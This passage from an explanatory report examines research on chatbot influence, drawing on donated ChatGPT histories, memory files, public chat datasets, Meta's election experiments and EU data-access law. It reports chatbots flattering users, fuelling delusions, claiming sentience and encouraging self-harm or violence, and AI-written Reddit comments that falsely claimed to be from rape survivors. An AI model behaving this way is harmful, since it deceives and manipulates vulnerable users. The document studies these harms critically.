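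The same problem affects the most alarming results. The team manually checked every user message that Gemini had flagged as suicidal or violent, and confirmed 69 suicidal and 82 violent messages. The paper reports that chatbots encouraged or facilitated self-harm after 9.9% of the suicidal messages. For encouraging or facilitating violence, it gives both 17% and one third. These rates rely on Gemini's labels for the chatbots' replies, and in the validation sample people confirmed only three of its ten flags for each kind of encouragement. The paper quotes a chatbot endorsing a user's wish for violent revenge, so this happened at least once, but the rates are very uncertain.

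### What a whole history shows

Eleven of the participants' files include dates, and each of these files covers between 346 and 1,006 days. Researchers can use them to follow changes that no single conversation would reveal. One person first asked for career advice, then came to rely on the chatbot for thinking about spiritual life and romance, and eventually planned a wedding with a character it was playing. Another started by generating fiction and came to believe that the chatbot was a sentient version of a fictional character. A classifier given only one conversation from the middle of that history could reasonably label it as role-play, which Anthropic's study of Claude did not count as reality distortion.

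Whole histories can also show where a user's instructions came from. One user asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality, then pasted the message into many later conversations and kept revising it. The chatbot told the user that the message had caused "emergent behavior". Any of the later transcripts alone would seem to show the user instructing the chatbot to act as a conscious being, with no sign that the chatbot had written the instruction.

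The researchers knew who some of the participants were, so they could also learn about events outside the chat. Journalists had investigated several cases before referring people to the study, and their reporting supported the events in the logs. In separate work, the team interviewed many of the participants, whose accounts also matched their logs. One participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

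Even these histories have gaps. Five participants supplied only one conversation each. ChatGPT also exports each conversation as a branching tree, because users can edit a message or ask for a different reply, and the researchers kept only one branch. A user who regenerated an answer until the chatbot agreed with him would appear to have received agreement on the first try. The discarded branches could help researchers study sycophancy, since they record which answers users rejected.

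### Why romance and long conversations go together

Conversations in these logs continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message, and they also tended to last longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient. Moore and colleagues suggest such messages might keep people talking, but acknowledge the data show only a correlation.

The correlation could arise even if romantic messages had no effect on conversation length. Suppose a woman has 100 conversations about errands, each ten messages long and none romantic. She also has five evening conversations with a companion character, each 200 messages long, in which one message in five is romantic. She stops when she gets sleepy, whatever the character says. The average romantic message is then followed by about 100 more messages, and the average non-romantic one by about 47, only because the romantic messages occur in conversations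 that would have been long anyway. The study controlled for how far through the conversation each message came, but that would not remove this difference.

Long conversations might also cause chatbots to claim sentience. The paper suggests that a chatbot's safeguards may weaken as a conversation goes on, which would make these claims more common in long conversations even if users ignored them. A developer could test whether the claims keep people talking by randomly varying how firmly its chatbot denies being conscious when users raise the subject.

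### Whether the user or the chatbot leads

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used the order of messages to study influence in histories from 19 people recruited in the same way. They modelled the chance that a user's next message would endorse a delusion as

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁C + b₂U,

where p is that chance, C is the lingering influence of the chatbot's earlier delusional messages, and U is the lingering influence of the user's own. Each delusional message adds to C or U, and its contribution then fades exponentially. A matching equation predicts the chatbot's messages.

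Removing the chatbot's influence on the user made the statistical model fit much worse. The test statistic was 2,988, when about 8 would have been statistically significant. Users' influence on the chatbot was strong but brief, halving in less than half a turn. The chatbot's influence on users was weaker at first but lasted almost twice as long. The chatbot's influence on itself lasted longest, with a half-life of about 2.5 turns. On average, its earlier delusional messages roughly tripled the odds that its next one would be delusional.

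This method tests for what economists call Granger causality, meaning that one series of events helps to predict another. It is better evidence of influence than finding that both sides said delusional things in the same conversation, but Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't proof. Suppose a man hints that his neighbours are tracking him, and the classifier misses the hint. The chatbot agrees with the hint, and he then states the belief outright. In the data, the chatbot's message comes first and predicts his, although he already held the belief. Such misses are common, because the classifier found only 80% of the user messages that people considered delusional.

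The chatbot's influence on itself is more believable, because its earlier replies are part of the text it receives when writing the next one. Researchers could test this without putting anyone at risk by editing the earlier replies and running the model again. In a related test, *DelusionEval* (2026) gave newer chatbots 677 donated conversation histories from 18 users who reported delusional spirals, and the chatbots still showed behaviours typical of those spirals. Like OpenAI's offline tests, this one doesn't show how the users would have responded to the new replies.

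### The price of starting from harm

Moore and colleagues chose people because they had come to harm, which social scientists call sampling on the outcome. This is efficient for studying something rare, but it cannot show how common the harm is or how dangerous any particular pattern is.

Suppose 100 out of a million users develop delusions, and a chatbot had told all 100 that their ideas were historic. If chatbots say this to 5% of other users, about one in 500 people who hear it develops delusions. If they say it to half, the figure is one in 5,000 and hearing it is a much weaker warning sign, even though the histories of the 100 would be identical in both cases.

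A comparison group of unharmed users would show whether romantic interest in the chatbot is more common among users who were harmed. Epidemiologists call this design a case-control study. The paper reports in one place that 15 of the 19 participants expressed romantic interest, and elsewhere that all 19 did. Using the lower number, the odds are 15 to 4, or 3.75. If 20 of 100 comparable unharmed users had done the same, their odds would be 20 to 80, or 0.25, and the odds ratio would be 15. If 70 of 100 had done so, the odds ratio would be only about 1.6. When a harm is rare, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the risk of harm among users who express romantic interest to the risk among those who don't. Researchers can therefore estimate that risk ratio without knowing how many users are harmed overall.

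The best comparison group would be people who used the same models in the same months and had similar mental health and social lives beforehand. It should include some who discussed AI consciousness at length, or wrote love scenes with ChatGPT, and were not harmed. Researchers should match the groups on facts from before the harm began. Matching on the total number of messages could hide the effect of a chatbot that harms people by keeping them talking. Even a well-matched group would not prove that the chatbot caused the harm, because the people who were harmed may have differed in ways nobody recorded.

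The 19 may not represent harmed users either. The Human Line Project had documented almost 300 cases, according to *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026). People who join such a group usually realise that something went wrong, whereas someone who still believes he has invented faster-than-light travel has no reason to report harm. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) partly addresses this by combining 95 first-hand reports with 90 from relatives, partners and others. Belief in AI consciousness was the most common theme there too, in 46% of the cases with delusions. The theme is therefore unlikely to be specific to the 19 histories, but this sample also includes only people who were harmed.

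### Histories from ordinary users

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) paid 300 people recruited through Prolific to request their ChatGPT histories and donate them. Half lived in the United States, so people outside Europe can evidently get their data too. The collection, InVivoGPT, contains about 825,000 exchanges from December 2022 to January 2026. Most donors wrote their messages without expecting researchers to read them, though they could have deleted embarrassing conversations before donating.

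These donors are not yet a suitable comparison group. They averaged about 5,500 messages each, against 20,600 in Moore's study, so researchers would have to focus on the heaviest users. They would also have to ask the donors whether ChatGPT had harmed them, since the original survey covered only demographics and how people used chatbots. Karnam and colleagues have promised not to share the histories and to delete them within three years of finishing the project. But Moore's classification tool is public, so Karnam's team could run it on their own data and publish only the rates. This would be an easy way to find out whether the sycophancy in the 19 histories was unusual.

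In these histories, the share of participants who treated ChatGPT as a companion at least once in a given month rose from around 40% in May 2024 to nearly 70% by mid-2025. Companionship remained a small part of their use, rising from 5.7% to 9.1% of the average participant's exchanges.

The study also measured "steering", in which ChatGPT ends a reply with a suggestion or question and the user goes along with it. The share of conversations in which this happened at least once rose from about 11% to almost 50% after the release of GPT-4o. Steering was more common when people treated ChatGPT as a companion (42%) than as an adviser (25%). Much of this influence must be harmless, because a user who accepts an offer to turn her notes into a table counts as steered. Longer conversations could explain part of the rise. If users had a 10% chance of accepting a suggestion in each exchange, 19% of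 two-exchange conversations and 47% of six-exchange conversations would include an acceptance.

### What ChatGPT remembers about people

Exported files can also contain ChatGPT's memories, which are short notes about a user that it can use in later conversations. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (ACM Web Conference, 2026), Dash, Wu and colleagues found 2,050 memories belonging to 65 of the 80 InVivoGPT donors they studied. ChatGPT had created 96% of the memories without being asked. The researchers identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "save", so they may have missed some, but *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports a similar figure of 95% for 7,051 memory updates.

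About 52% of the memories ChatGPT had saved described the user's psychology, most often their desires. One recorded that a user had felt lonely at times and wanted more companionship, and another that a user feared failure over career decisions. About 35% of the donors had health information in their saved memories, although OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to remember sensitive facts unless users ask it to.

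The paper describes 84% of the memories as directly grounded in what users wrote. That figure seems to be the average share of a memory's words that appear somewhere in the user's history, and common words would appear in any long history. In a more useful check, GPT-4o judged whether each memory followed from what the user had said. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. When one user asked for bands like Nirvana, for instance, ChatGPT recorded that the user liked Nirvana.

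These notes contain much of what someone would need to manipulate a user, like the files on lonely or suggestible people mentioned in the discussion of Clio. Dash and colleagues did not test whether ChatGPT uses the notes that way, and a chatbot could also use its knowledge of a user's fear of failure to be kinder. The notes also matter for interpreting transcripts. If ChatGPT tells a woman that she will regret playing safe again, a researcher with only that conversation might consider it generic encouragement, but one who also had the notes could see that ChatGPT had a note about the fear it was touching on.

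### Conversations that anyone can read

In November 2025, the Washington Post published an analysis of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations. Users had created links to share these chats, and the Internet Archive had preserved them, according to an extract in beSpacific's *We analyzed 47,000 ChatGPT conversations. Here’s what people really use it for*. The Post found that ChatGPT began its replies with words like "yes" or "correct" almost ten times as often as with words like "no" or "wrong".

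This is weak evidence of sycophancy. "Yes" is the right answer to "Can you make this shorter?", and a ratio of ten to one would be alarming only if users were wrong much more than one time in eleven. To measure sycophancy, researchers would have to identify conversations where the user was mistaken and count how often ChatGPT agreed.

People also share unusual conversations, such as funny, impressive or disturbing ones. The Post found emotional discussion in about 10% of the chats, while Gizmodo notes that OpenAI's own figure is under 3% of messages. Gizmodo suggests that different methods or the choice of which chats to share could explain the gap, and the two figures also use different units.

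WildChat, released by the Allen Institute for AI, is far larger. Its conversations come from a separate chatbot service that used OpenAI's models and told users it would publish what they wrote, so people with something private to discuss had good reason to use another service. The version that Karnam and colleagues examined has 4.7 million conversations from 2.6 million users, but nearly 95% of users had only one conversation. Only 837 met InVivoGPT's standard of at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, and even they averaged 2.6 exchanges per conversation, compared with 6 in the donated histories. WildChat is therefore poorly suited to studying dependence or beliefs that develop over months.

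It is doubtful that WildChat is largely representative of how people use chatbots, although an earlier Post analysis, excerpted in beSpacific's *What do people really ask chatbots?*, said researchers considered it so. Willison's (2024) blog entry on the analysis, *4th August 2024*, lists creative writing and role-play as 21% of a sample of 458 queries, ahead of homework at 18%. In the donated histories, the most common subjects were health and finance, and role-play made up 6.4% of conversations. The categories and dates differ, but a service that publishes every conversation would probably attract more stories and fewer questions about symptoms.

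LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations with 25 models, collected in 2023 from a free website where people could try chatbots and compare their answers. Many visitors came to test the models, and the collection probably includes few people who confide in one chatbot every night. It also predates GPT-4o and ChatGPT's memory feature, so it provides little evidence about the influence of current products.

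WildChat has a further weakness as evidence about ChatGPT, because its users reached OpenAI's models through another service. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) found that how people access a model affects how sycophantic it is. The paper also cites earlier work in which sycophancy varied with the user's language and the subject. A sycophancy rate from WildChat would therefore be a poor estimate of the rate in ChatGPT, even if the classifier made no mistakes.

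Public collections are better suited to testing methods. Because anyone can read the text, one team can check another's labels message by message, and researchers can correct a classifier for flattery or isolation many times before a developer runs it on private logs. WildChat's users knew that their words would be public, but many of the people in the Post's collection may not have. In July 2025, OpenAI removed the option to make shared chats searchable after some people had published theirs by accident.

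## Meta's 2020 election experiments with outside researchers

Chat histories don't show what users would have thought or done without the AI, and usually only the company can run experiments on its ordinary users to find out. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran such experiments on its platforms with outside academics during the 2020 US presidential election. It changed what tens of thousands of consenting users saw in their feeds, and surveys tracked their political attitudes before and after the vote.

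These experiments studied the influence of Meta's feed-ranking algorithm, the program that chooses which posts each user sees and in what order. Chatbots work differently, but the project was much larger than OpenAI's trial with MIT, and an independent observer documented how the project worked. It therefore helps show what academics can learn from a company's experiments and what the company can still keep from them.

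### Who controlled what

Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker led the academic side. The University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* lists 15 other academics in the core team. The observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, attended more than 500 hours of meetings. He described the arrangement to Hendrix (2023) in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

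| | Outside academics | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and design | Controlled the research design and had the final say on the analysis plan | Could refuse on privacy or legal grounds, and ruled out newly invented changes to the feed |
| Individual users' data | Could not hold the raw data, but checked code and watched analyses on shared screens | Held the raw data |
| Money | Took none from Meta | Paid for the study |
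| Publication | Lead authors controlled the text | Had employees among the co-authors, but could not block a paper |

Facebook recruited participants through survey invitations at the top of their feeds. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports that everyone in the experiment gave informed consent and could withdraw, but did not know which version of the feed they had. The team registered its analysis plan before it had any data. Under a stopping rule, it would have ended the intervention before the election if certain measures of participants' welfare had changed much more than expected.

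Other academics can apply to use the de-identified data through an archive at the University of Michigan, to check the findings or do new research on elections. By contrast, nobody outside Anthropic can rerun the analysis in its study of 1.5 million Claude conversations.

### Two changes to the feed

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of switching off the ranking algorithm on Facebook and Instagram. For three months, a random group of users saw posts in chronological order, while a control group kept the usual algorithm. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform. Users with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes did not change significantly.

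Nyhan and colleagues tested the common worry that people in "echo chambers" become more extreme because they mostly hear from those who agree with them. They found that the median American Facebook user got 50.4% of feed content from sources that shared their political leaning and 14.7% from sources on the other side. Most of this content was not political. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, Facebook moved posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups down the feed for a random half of the participants. The final sample had 23,377 people.

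Like-minded sources supplied 36.2% of what the treated group saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group, or about 92 posts a day instead of 143. Some of the replacement posts came from sources on the other political side, but more came from sources with no clear leaning. People in the treated group also became more likely to click on, like or share the like-minded posts they still saw, which partly offset the reduction.

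None of the eight main measures of attitudes changed significantly. They included belief in false claims and affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero. For comparison, affective polarization in the US rose by about 1.1 standard deviations between 1978 and 2020, or about 25 points on a 100-point scale. On that scale, 0.03 standard deviations is roughly 0.7 points.

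Insensitive surveys are unlikely to explain these results. In a third experiment, the team removed reshared posts from people's feeds, which lowered their knowledge of the news by 0.07 standard deviations but again did not measurably change their attitudes. The surveys could evidently detect small effects on what people knew.

### What no effect means when only one feed changes

The experiments are strong evidence that changing an individual user's feed in these ways for a few months has little effect, on average, on their political attitudes. They are much weaker evidence about what would happen if Facebook changed everyone's feed.

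Let Y(a, b) be a user's attitude when her own feed is a and everyone else's feed is b, where 0 is the usual feed and 1 is the changed one. The effect on her of changing every feed is

Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) = [Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)] + [Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0)].

The first bracket is the effect on her of changing only her own feed, and the experiments estimated its average. The second is the effect on her of changing everyone else's feed. The treated groups included only a tiny share of Facebook's 231 million monthly American users, so the experiments provide almost no information about the second bracket. That effect could be large, because if the algorithm rewards angry posts, politicians and newspapers will write more of them, and a user with a chronological feed will read them too. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* makes this criticism of the study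 by Guess and colleagues.

This problem should be smaller in chatbot experiments, since ChatGPT's responses to one user rarely depend on its responses to another. But some of it would remain, because if a chatbot convinces a man that his wife is manipulative, that will affect her even if she has never used one.

Three months is also short compared with the years most participants had already spent on Facebook. Cunningham's (2023) rough guess is that, because of this and other differences, social media's total contribution to polarization could be 10 or 20 times what these experiments would measure. The experiments could have missed an effect of up to about 0.03 standard deviations, which would imply a total contribution of 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations. That is between a quarter and a bit over half of the rise in American polarization since 1978.

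Cunningham doesn't believe social media caused most of the rise in polarization. Polarization had been growing for 20 years before social media existed, it grew fastest among the groups that used the internet least, and it has not risen in the same way in many other countries with the same platforms. He argues that this evidence is more informative than the experiments about whether social media caused the rise. This seems right, and it is a reason not to read "no detectable effect" as "no effect".

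The averages could also conceal a susceptible minority, as in the persuasion experiments. If the changed feed shifted 1% of users by a full standard deviation, the average would move by 0.01 standard deviations, about half the smallest effect on affective polarization that Nyhan and colleagues could reliably detect. They looked for differences between groups defined by characteristics such as ideology and digital literacy, and none of 272 estimates was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. A study of manipulation by chatbots would instead need to group people by loneliness, mental illness and heavy use, and to recruit enough people in each group.

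Nyhan and colleagues reduced exposure to like-minded content instead of increasing it, because they thought increasing it might do harm. They acknowledge that more exposure could polarize people even if less exposure does not make them less polarized. Ethical experiments on manipulation by chatbots will have the same limitation.

### Independence by permission

Wagner concluded that the studies were rigorous and trustworthy, but that the project should not be a model for others. He called it "independence by permission", because the academics were free only within limits Meta set.

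For example, the lead researchers on one of the papers asked for data on who follows whom, but Meta's staff refused to provide it for individual users. After *Science* had accepted the paper, one of the academics said it was a pity they had not had such data, and a Meta researcher replied that they could have had it. Another team on the same project was already using a version of it. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was a misunderstanding. Former Meta employees had told him that the company's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. Outsiders who have never seen the database will not always know what precise questions to ask.

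The order of the papers also helped Meta. The project planned 17 papers, and Meta's researchers recommended finishing the experiments first. They had told Wagner that the experiments were probably the least likely to find large effects. The first headlines suggested that Facebook was not to blame for American polarization. The order may have been innocent, because experiments are quicker to analyse and easier to publish in leading journals. At least one later paper was also reassuring for Meta. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* found that removing political advertisements for six weeks had no detectable effect on either platform's users. So the early papers were probably not a misleading selection, but the academics could not have known that when they agreed to the order.

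Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the first papers added to research showing "little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful affective polarization". The word "alone" makes his claim hard to dispute and nearly irrelevant because, as Wagner says, serious researchers don't claim social media is the only cause. *Science* objected to Clegg's interpretation. Meta had wanted to release his statement before the papers came out, but held it back when Stroud and Tucker protested.

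Meta seems to have kept its promises. It gave up the right to block papers before it knew the results, which is a lot for a company to concede. Most of its executives were not supposed to see the findings until a few weeks before publication. The academics could not have run experiments this large on Facebook any other way.

Wagner's criticism is therefore strongest where it concerns the choice of questions. A company can shape the evidence by deciding which experiments researchers may run, even if it honestly publishes every result. Early in the project, some academics wanted to design new ways of ranking posts and test whether they reduced polarization. Meta refused, so the team could test only fairly blunt changes, such as chronological order.

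The academics also depended on Meta's tools. A Facebook classifier labeled users and pages as liberal or conservative, and those labels determined which posts counted as "like-minded". *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, a later critique of the collaboration, argues that such dependence makes findings harder to replicate. This is a smaller concern than the limits on questions, because Nyhan and colleagues checked the classifier against what participants said about their own politics.

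### The algorithm that changed during the study

In autumn 2020, Facebook introduced temporary "break glass" measures to limit election misinformation and unrest. *We Know a Little About Meta's Break Glass Measures* (Jackson, 2024) reports that these measures slowed the spread of viral posts and tightened the moderation of inflammatory ones. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) counts 63 such changes during the experiments and notes that Guess and colleagues did not report them.

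The control group in the chronological-feed experiment used the algorithm that Facebook was changing. Bagchi and colleagues show that the emergency measures reduced the amount of misinformation this group saw. Guess and colleagues had found that people saw more untrustworthy content without the algorithm than with it. Some of that difference may have come from the emergency measures, which Facebook later withdrew, so the finding may not mean that the algorithm normally protects people from misinformation.

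The random assignment still worked, so the comparison correctly estimates the difference between a chronological feed and the algorithm Facebook was using at the time. That estimate may not hold for the algorithm in an ordinary month. The same caution applies to the findings on attitudes, because a tamer algorithm leaves less influence for a chronological feed to remove. It applies less to the experiment on like-minded content, where both groups used the emergency version of the ranking algorithm.

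Wagner responded that Facebook had publicly announced it was changing the algorithm, though the researchers had not discussed this widely among themselves, according to Courthouse News. Meta therefore did not hide the changes, but the team can still be faulted for leaving them out of the paper.

Bagchi and colleagues also raise the more worrying possibility that a company could adjust its algorithm to look better during a study. Registering the study in advance tells the company what the researchers will measure, as University College Dublin explains in its account of the letter. There is no sign that Meta did this in 2020, when it had obvious reasons to want a calmer Facebook. But a chatbot developer could do it even more easily, since rewriting a system prompt can change a model's manner within hours, as OpenAI's response to the flattering GPT-4o update showed. Academics working with a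 developer should insist on a dated list of every change to the model, its instructions and its safety filters during the study.

The findings would become outdated even with a complete list. Munger notes in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that Instagram moved to a much more algorithmic feed in 2021, two years before the papers appeared. Chatbots change faster, so a three-year project on GPT-4o would have produced findings about a model that OpenAI had long since replaced.

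### Experiments that bypass the platform

Researchers can change what people see on a platform without asking its owner. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports on an experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2025, with 1,256 American users of X. The volunteers installed a browser extension that moved posts expressing hostility to the other party or contempt for democracy either up or down in their feeds. After ten days, people who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about two points colder.

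The extension used the kind of researcher-designed ranking that Meta had refused to test, and it did affect polarization. The contrast suggests that the choice of intervention matters a great deal. Moving all posts from like-minded friends down the feed mostly demotes posts such as holiday photographs and recipes, while the extension acted only on the posts most likely to make people angry. The platform, year and measure also differed, so the contrast doesn't prove that Meta's refusal hid an effect.

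Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used an even simpler method in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*. X lets users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, so the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, which let the researchers measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

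Switching it on moved people's views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, they became more likely to regard the criminal investigations into Donald Trump as unacceptable. Switching it off had almost no effect on views. The estimate was 0.02 standard deviations, precise enough to rule out the change of about −0.12 that would have reversed the effect of switching it on.

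Gauthier and colleagues think the reason is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. If so, the experiment by Guess and colleagues could have missed an influence that Facebook's algorithm had already had on users, because it switched the algorithm off for people who had used it for years. Neither study found a change in affective polarization.

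The explanation has some weaknesses. People who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure, and X's algorithm favoured conservative posts, which Facebook's may not have done. But the same asymmetry could easily arise with chatbots. If a flattering chatbot has persuaded a man that he is a misunderstood genius, a month with a more candid version may not change his mind. An experiment that removed the flattery and found no improvement would not show that the flattery had been harmless. Researchers would learn more from people who are just starting to use a chatbot.

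Because Gauthier and colleagues worked independently of X, they had to rely mostly on participants' word that they had kept to their assigned feed, and their sample was too small to study most subgroups. X could also have changed its algorithm during the study without their knowledge, so working independently of the platform does not solve the problem that Bagchi and colleagues identified.

A browser extension could work on chatbots too. With volunteers' consent, it could remove compliments from ChatGPT's replies, or delete a companion chatbot's plea to stay when a user says goodbye. Researchers could then compare these volunteers with others who saw the original text. This would work only for people who use the chatbot in a browser, which excludes voice conversations and most use of companion apps. The unedited reply would also remain in the conversation the chatbot processes, so the chatbot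 might refer to praise the user never saw. Still, this is one of the few ways outsiders could run a randomised test on a real product without the developer's help.

### The experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They did this without involving Reddit or telling the forum's members or volunteer moderators. The researchers later told the moderators, who revealed the experiment in April 2025.

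The AI accounts posted more than 1,700 comments. In some, they claimed experiences that no AI could have had, such as surviving rape or working as a trauma counsellor. For some comments, a second model first inferred characteristics such as age, gender and politics from the other user's posting history, so that the argument could be tailored to that user. In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the AI comments changed people's minds several times as often as human ones did.

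If that figure is right, it is striking evidence of influence in ordinary use, because the users were unpaid and were discussing opinions they really held. But the comparison is biased in the AI's favor, because every AI comment was an attempt to persuade, while many human comments in such a forum ask for clarification or make a joke. The researchers decided not to publish after the public reaction, so the work never went through peer review in a journal.

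The researchers argued that people behave differently when they know they are talking to an AI, and that someone using AI to manipulate a forum would not announce it. They also said they had checked each comment for harm before posting it. The first argument is correct in that an experiment on hidden AI persuasion needs some concealment. Participants in Meta's experiments also did not know how their feeds had changed.

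But those participants had agreed to be in a study, and the forum's members had not. The researchers lied to the members about rape and trauma to change their minds. That is manipulation by the definition used here, and it is what the researchers wanted to warn about. The experiment also broke the forum's rules on undisclosed AI. The university's ethics committee had advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The university later gave the lead researcher a formal warning.

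The Zurich team could have used a less harmful design. OpenAI had already measured how persuasive its models were by having them answer old posts from the same forum and paying raters to judge the answers. That method is less realistic, but it doesn't deceive forum members. The team could also have asked members to join a study in which some replies over the next few months might come from an AI, and told them afterwards which ones had. Volunteers would have been more suspicious than usual, so the estimate would probably have been too low, but a known underestimate would still have been useful for studying whether AI can persuade people without their noticing.

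### What AI developers have offered

OpenAI's partnership with MIT came closest to Meta's arrangement, but its trial used paid recruits instead of existing customers. In Anthropic's 2026 pilot, outside teams chose their own questions but could not change what Claude said to anyone. The Meta project was valuable because academics randomly varied what the company's existing users received, which neither AI project did.

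A chatbot developer could run a similar collaboration without all of Meta's restrictions. It could invite a random sample of users to join, as Facebook did, and let academics propose changes to the chatbot's behaviour, subject to ethical review. For example, they might test a version that declines to judge people based only on the user's description. A foundation or public body could pay for the study. Participants could also agree to let named researchers read their conversations, giving the academics the raw data that Wagner thinks independent research requires. The researchers would have more freedom than Meta allowed, but their independence would still depend on the developer's permission, since it could refuse.

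In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed this as part of a plan to control the pace of AI development. Given that purpose, the evaluators have reason to focus on dangerous capabilities and the security of new models, and working inside the company does not in itself entitle them to see conversation logs or the results of A/B tests. They will probably see little about influence on users unless their terms of access mention it. Those terms should also let them publish what they find, since Meta's own researchers knew a great deal about their users that the public learned only from leaks and lawsuits.

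## Data obtained by law: European access rules, regulators and courts

The academics who worked with Meta could study only what the company allowed, but a law can remove a company's power to refuse. Since October 2025, EU law has let researchers ask a regulator to make a large platform share internal data. In August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, brought ChatGPT under the same law. Regulators and courts in the United States and Britain also obtain records from technology companies, but for their own purposes.

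### How Article 40 works

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, once the Commission has designated them. Article 40 requires these services to give researchers two kinds of data.

| | Public data: Article 40(12) | Internal data: Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
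| What it covers | Whatever anyone can see on the service, such as public posts | Data that only the company holds |
| Who can apply | Researchers independent of commercial interests, including those at non-profits | Researchers who also belong to a research organisation and pass a regulator's vetting |
| Who decides | The company | A national regulator |
| In effect since | 2023 | October 2025 |

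According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), vetted researchers must disclose their funding, show that they can keep the data secure, and publish their results free of charge. Their project must also study a "systemic risk" in the EU or a company's efforts to reduce one. The listed risks include harm to elections, consumers, minors and people's mental well-being, though the list does not name manipulation. A study of whether a chatbot makes lonely teenagers dependent on it would easily fit these categories.

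Suppose a psychologist in Vienna wants to know whether ChatGPT's heaviest users become more dependent on it over time. She applies through an online portal, either to Austria's regulator or directly to Ireland's, Coimisiún na Meán, which is responsible for OpenAI. The Austrian regulator would forward her application with a preliminary opinion, but the Irish regulator decides. Within 80 working days, or longer if it explains the delay, it must send OpenAI a "reasoned request" for the data or tell her why it will not.

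OpenAI could then ask the regulator to amend the request, for example because the data do not exist. Commercial concerns do not automatically justify refusal, but they can justify stricter conditions, such as requiring her to work inside a secure system. OpenAI could also ask for mediation, which cannot bind the regulator. *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*, a 2026 guide by the law firm Matheson, adds that a company may have to appeal under Irish broadcasting law if it thinks a researcher is entitled to no data at all. The regulator can withdraw access if she stops meeting the conditions.

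Much of this procedure comes from the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), a delegated act (detailed rules made under an existing law) that took effect on 29 October 2025. The regulation also addresses two problems from the Meta project. Companies should publish catalogues of their data, and researchers may request data that a catalogue leaves out, so they have to guess less about what data exists. Companies should also supply documentation such as changelogs, which could show whether a system changed during the study period.

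The act's preamble gives the results of A/B tests as an example of data researchers can request, and this may be the most useful part of the act for research on manipulation. In principle, researchers could ask OpenAI how many users were in a test like the one in April 2025, what it measured and what the results were.

### What the first applicants received

The non-profit AlgorithmWatch applied on the day the rules took effect for Google's data on how many people still visit websites after a search, and how many stop at the AI-written summary above the results. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, write that the group is already using its access to investigate this, but the announcement they link to describes only a request. When Matheson published its guide, the Irish regulator had not yet sent a reasoned request to any company,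 and had reportedly rejected one application.

The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that national regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 and were still assessing them. Most were for social media data, although some concerned AI features. This is a slow start for a procedure that has a 16-week target and had been running for nearly seven months, but some of the applications may have been recent.

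Researchers have more experience with requesting public data, and that experience has been mostly discouraging. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) reports that the Commission found X had accepted only 4.7% of requests. X rejected applicants who could not prove that they would use the data only for research on systemic risks. The German article *Digital Services Act* reports that the Commission rejected this reading of the law and treated any delay of more than two months as unlawful. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers.

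Courts can also order platforms to provide data. In February 2026, a Berlin court ordered X to give the non-profit Democracy Reporting International access to public data for research ahead of Hungary's elections. The group had lost an earlier case about German elections because it had waited too long to sue. Five months after the ruling, the Commission accepted X's promises to make access free and process applications faster. In *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers*, Samuel (2026) warns that X may have made these promises mainly to avoid daily penalties, and that only new applications will show whether anything has changed.

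X could reject those applicants because companies decide on requests for public data themselves. OpenAI will not decide on requests for internal data, but it could delay them through amendment requests, mediation and appeals, perhaps until it had replaced the model in question.

### Which chatbots the law covers

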